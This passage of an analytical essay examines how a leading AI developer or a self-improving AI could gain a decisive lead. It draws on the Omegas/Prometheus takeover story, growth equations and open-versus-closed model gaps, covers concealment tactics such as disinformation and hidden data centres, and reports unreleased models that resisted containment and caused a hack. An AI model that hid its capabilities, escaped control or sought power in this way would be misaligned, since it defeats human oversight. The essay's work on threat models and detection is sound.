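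The United States didn't use its four-year nuclear monopoly to take over the world, but Bostrom gave reasons to think that a superintelligent AI would be less hesitant. A government has to worry about disloyal officials and divided public opinion, whereas copies of an AI might all share the same goals. This argument applies best to an AI acting for itself. It is weaker for the Omegas because they are people, and any of them could lose their nerve or talk to a journalist.

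A lead can also matter more over time even if it stays the same length. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap in capability between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The growth equation dA/dt = kA^r shows how. Suppose two companies follow the same curve, with *k* at 0.7 a year, but one is always three months behind. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's AI is as its rival's.

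| *r* | At the start | After the leader's thousandfold gain | After its millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1.2 | 1.19 | 1.92 | 9.1 |

A three-month lead matters less and less if progress slows, but eventually gives the leader a ninefold advantage if progress accelerates, though only after an enormous total gain. The effect of the lead also depends on how long each new system takes to build, since three months is one generation if a system takes three months and about 90 generations if it takes a day.

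The leader still has to turn this advantage into power before the rival catches up. The Omegas need about two years to get better hardware and trusted news channels, and a rival three months behind would have them almost as soon. The leader would have to stop the rival within three months, such as by buying up the available chips, and the rival would probably notice.

### The gap between open and closed models

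Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. These open-weight models show how quickly others can match what the leading companies sell. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a common index and looked up when a closed model on public sale had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, and the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

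The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Epoch AI, which averages over such jumps, finds that open models have been about four months behind since January 2026.

The size of the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trail by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The gap also looks larger in work with real users. Kimi ranked second on Artificial Analysis's index in October, but a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions with AI agents puts it 13th, according to the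 Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

A single release can quickly change how far open models lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds its widest gap, almost ten months, at DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. The study of 17 benchmarks finds the smallest gap around DeepSeek's next major model, R1, a month later.

On these figures, a company that sells a new AI can expect two to ten months before a competing open model appears. After that, many companies can run the same open model and compete on price alone. Few individuals can run one, because even a compressed copy of Kimi takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a home computer.

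### Learning from a rival's answers

Competitors can catch up faster through distillation, in which they train a model on a stronger model's outputs. They send the stronger model many questions, discard the answers that fail a check, and train their own model on the rest. This is much cheaper than the original research because their model learns from worked solutions instead of having to find good methods by trial and error, as the stronger model did.

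In 2025, DeepSeek trained a fairly small model on worked solutions from its R1 model, and the small model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error instead, it solved only 47 per cent.

Distillation works less well for getting ahead than for catching up, because the student learns only what the teacher already does, and only in areas the student's developer thought to ask about. The teacher's owner can also hide the model's reasoning and block customers who send suspiciously many questions. Raschka's comparison can't show how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation and how much from their developers' own discoveries.

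The Omegas reveal unusually little about Prometheus through their products. Someone could train a good transcription program on a million of their transcripts, or a better film-making program on their films, but wouldn't learn how Prometheus programs AI systems, because customers can't query Prometheus directly.

### Selling a model or keeping it back

A company that sells access to its best model earns money, attracts investors and can learn from its customers. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might pull ahead of open ones by training directly on users' feedback. But selling access also lets rivals see what is possible and copy the model's answers, and it takes up chips that the company could have used for research.

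Withholding a model protects the company's lead but brings in no money to cover the model's cost. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month until a rival matches it. The company needs a five-month lead to recover its money, and with only three months it loses $400 million. According to an Epoch AI discussion of growth theories, innovators in general may need a temporary monopoly to justify the cost of innovating. If rivals could copy every new model within days, investors might stop paying for new models, and the loop would slow down.

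Companies can avoid part of this conflict by selling one model and using a stronger one themselves. More than two dozen people told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If a company finishes a model in June and releases it in September, and an open model matches it in December, the gap is six months, though the release dates suggest three.

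Safety concerns, more than commercial secrecy, are the reason for holding these models back. Mills reports that the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

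If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, open models might soon match everything on public sale. Outsiders who compared only public models would then wrongly conclude that the companies had lost their lead, even as it kept growing. These companies would also be closer to the Omegas' position than any company that sells its best model.

They still wouldn't be alone. Both companies have such models, and each independently found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so neither seems far ahead of the other.

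### How outsiders could notice

The Omegas expect governments to do almost anything to stop them, including kidnapping, so they take many precautions. In the version Nautilus printed, they avoid making films with lifelike simulated actors, though Prometheus already could, and build their own data centres partly because huge cloud bills might look suspicious. They claim to buy their films from small studios in places few journalists will visit, such as Yakutsk in Siberia. When people speculate anyway that the company has a powerful AI, the Omegas respond with a disinformation campaign and hire real screenwriters as cover.

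A real project that grew as fast would leave traces with many organisations that have no reason to help it.

| Who might notice | What they would see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Online marketplaces | Thousands of accounts that work in the same way at all hours | Check identities, withhold payment |
| Rival companies | High-quality products at prices that no known method allows | Copy them, hire away staff, complain to regulators |
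| Customers | A supplier that nobody has ever met | Ask who did the work, or buy elsewhere |
| Banks and tax offices | Large profits from companies with few employees | Investigate the owners, freeze accounts |
| Chipmakers and power companies | Very large orders from unknown buyers | Limit supplies, alert the authorities |

None of these signs would prove that somebody had a self-improving AI. A marketplace might take the accounts for ordinary fraud and not investigate further. The Omegas' best protection is that each organisation sees only a small part of the business. But they need all their deceptions to last for years, and a single journalist who travelled to Yakutsk could expose the film studios.

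Outsiders can also find out about secret models. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Companies also publicise their private models when they announce a famous proof produced by one.

Ord suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These reports would give useful warning, because the most extreme kind of growth requires generation times to shrink rapidly. He also mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and compulsory pauses when an AI reaches certain levels. Such rules would work only if somebody could check the companies' figures. METR's staff got into Anthropic at the company's invitation, and the company then decided what they could publish.

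A response also has to come in time and have a clear aim. Prometheus's opponents in the story include media companies, political parties and much of the business elite, but change comes so fast that they can't agree on what to demand. Many industries ask for a bailout. The Omegas fear that a government would rather steal their code than shut them down. That government would then have both an army and the same lead over everyone else.
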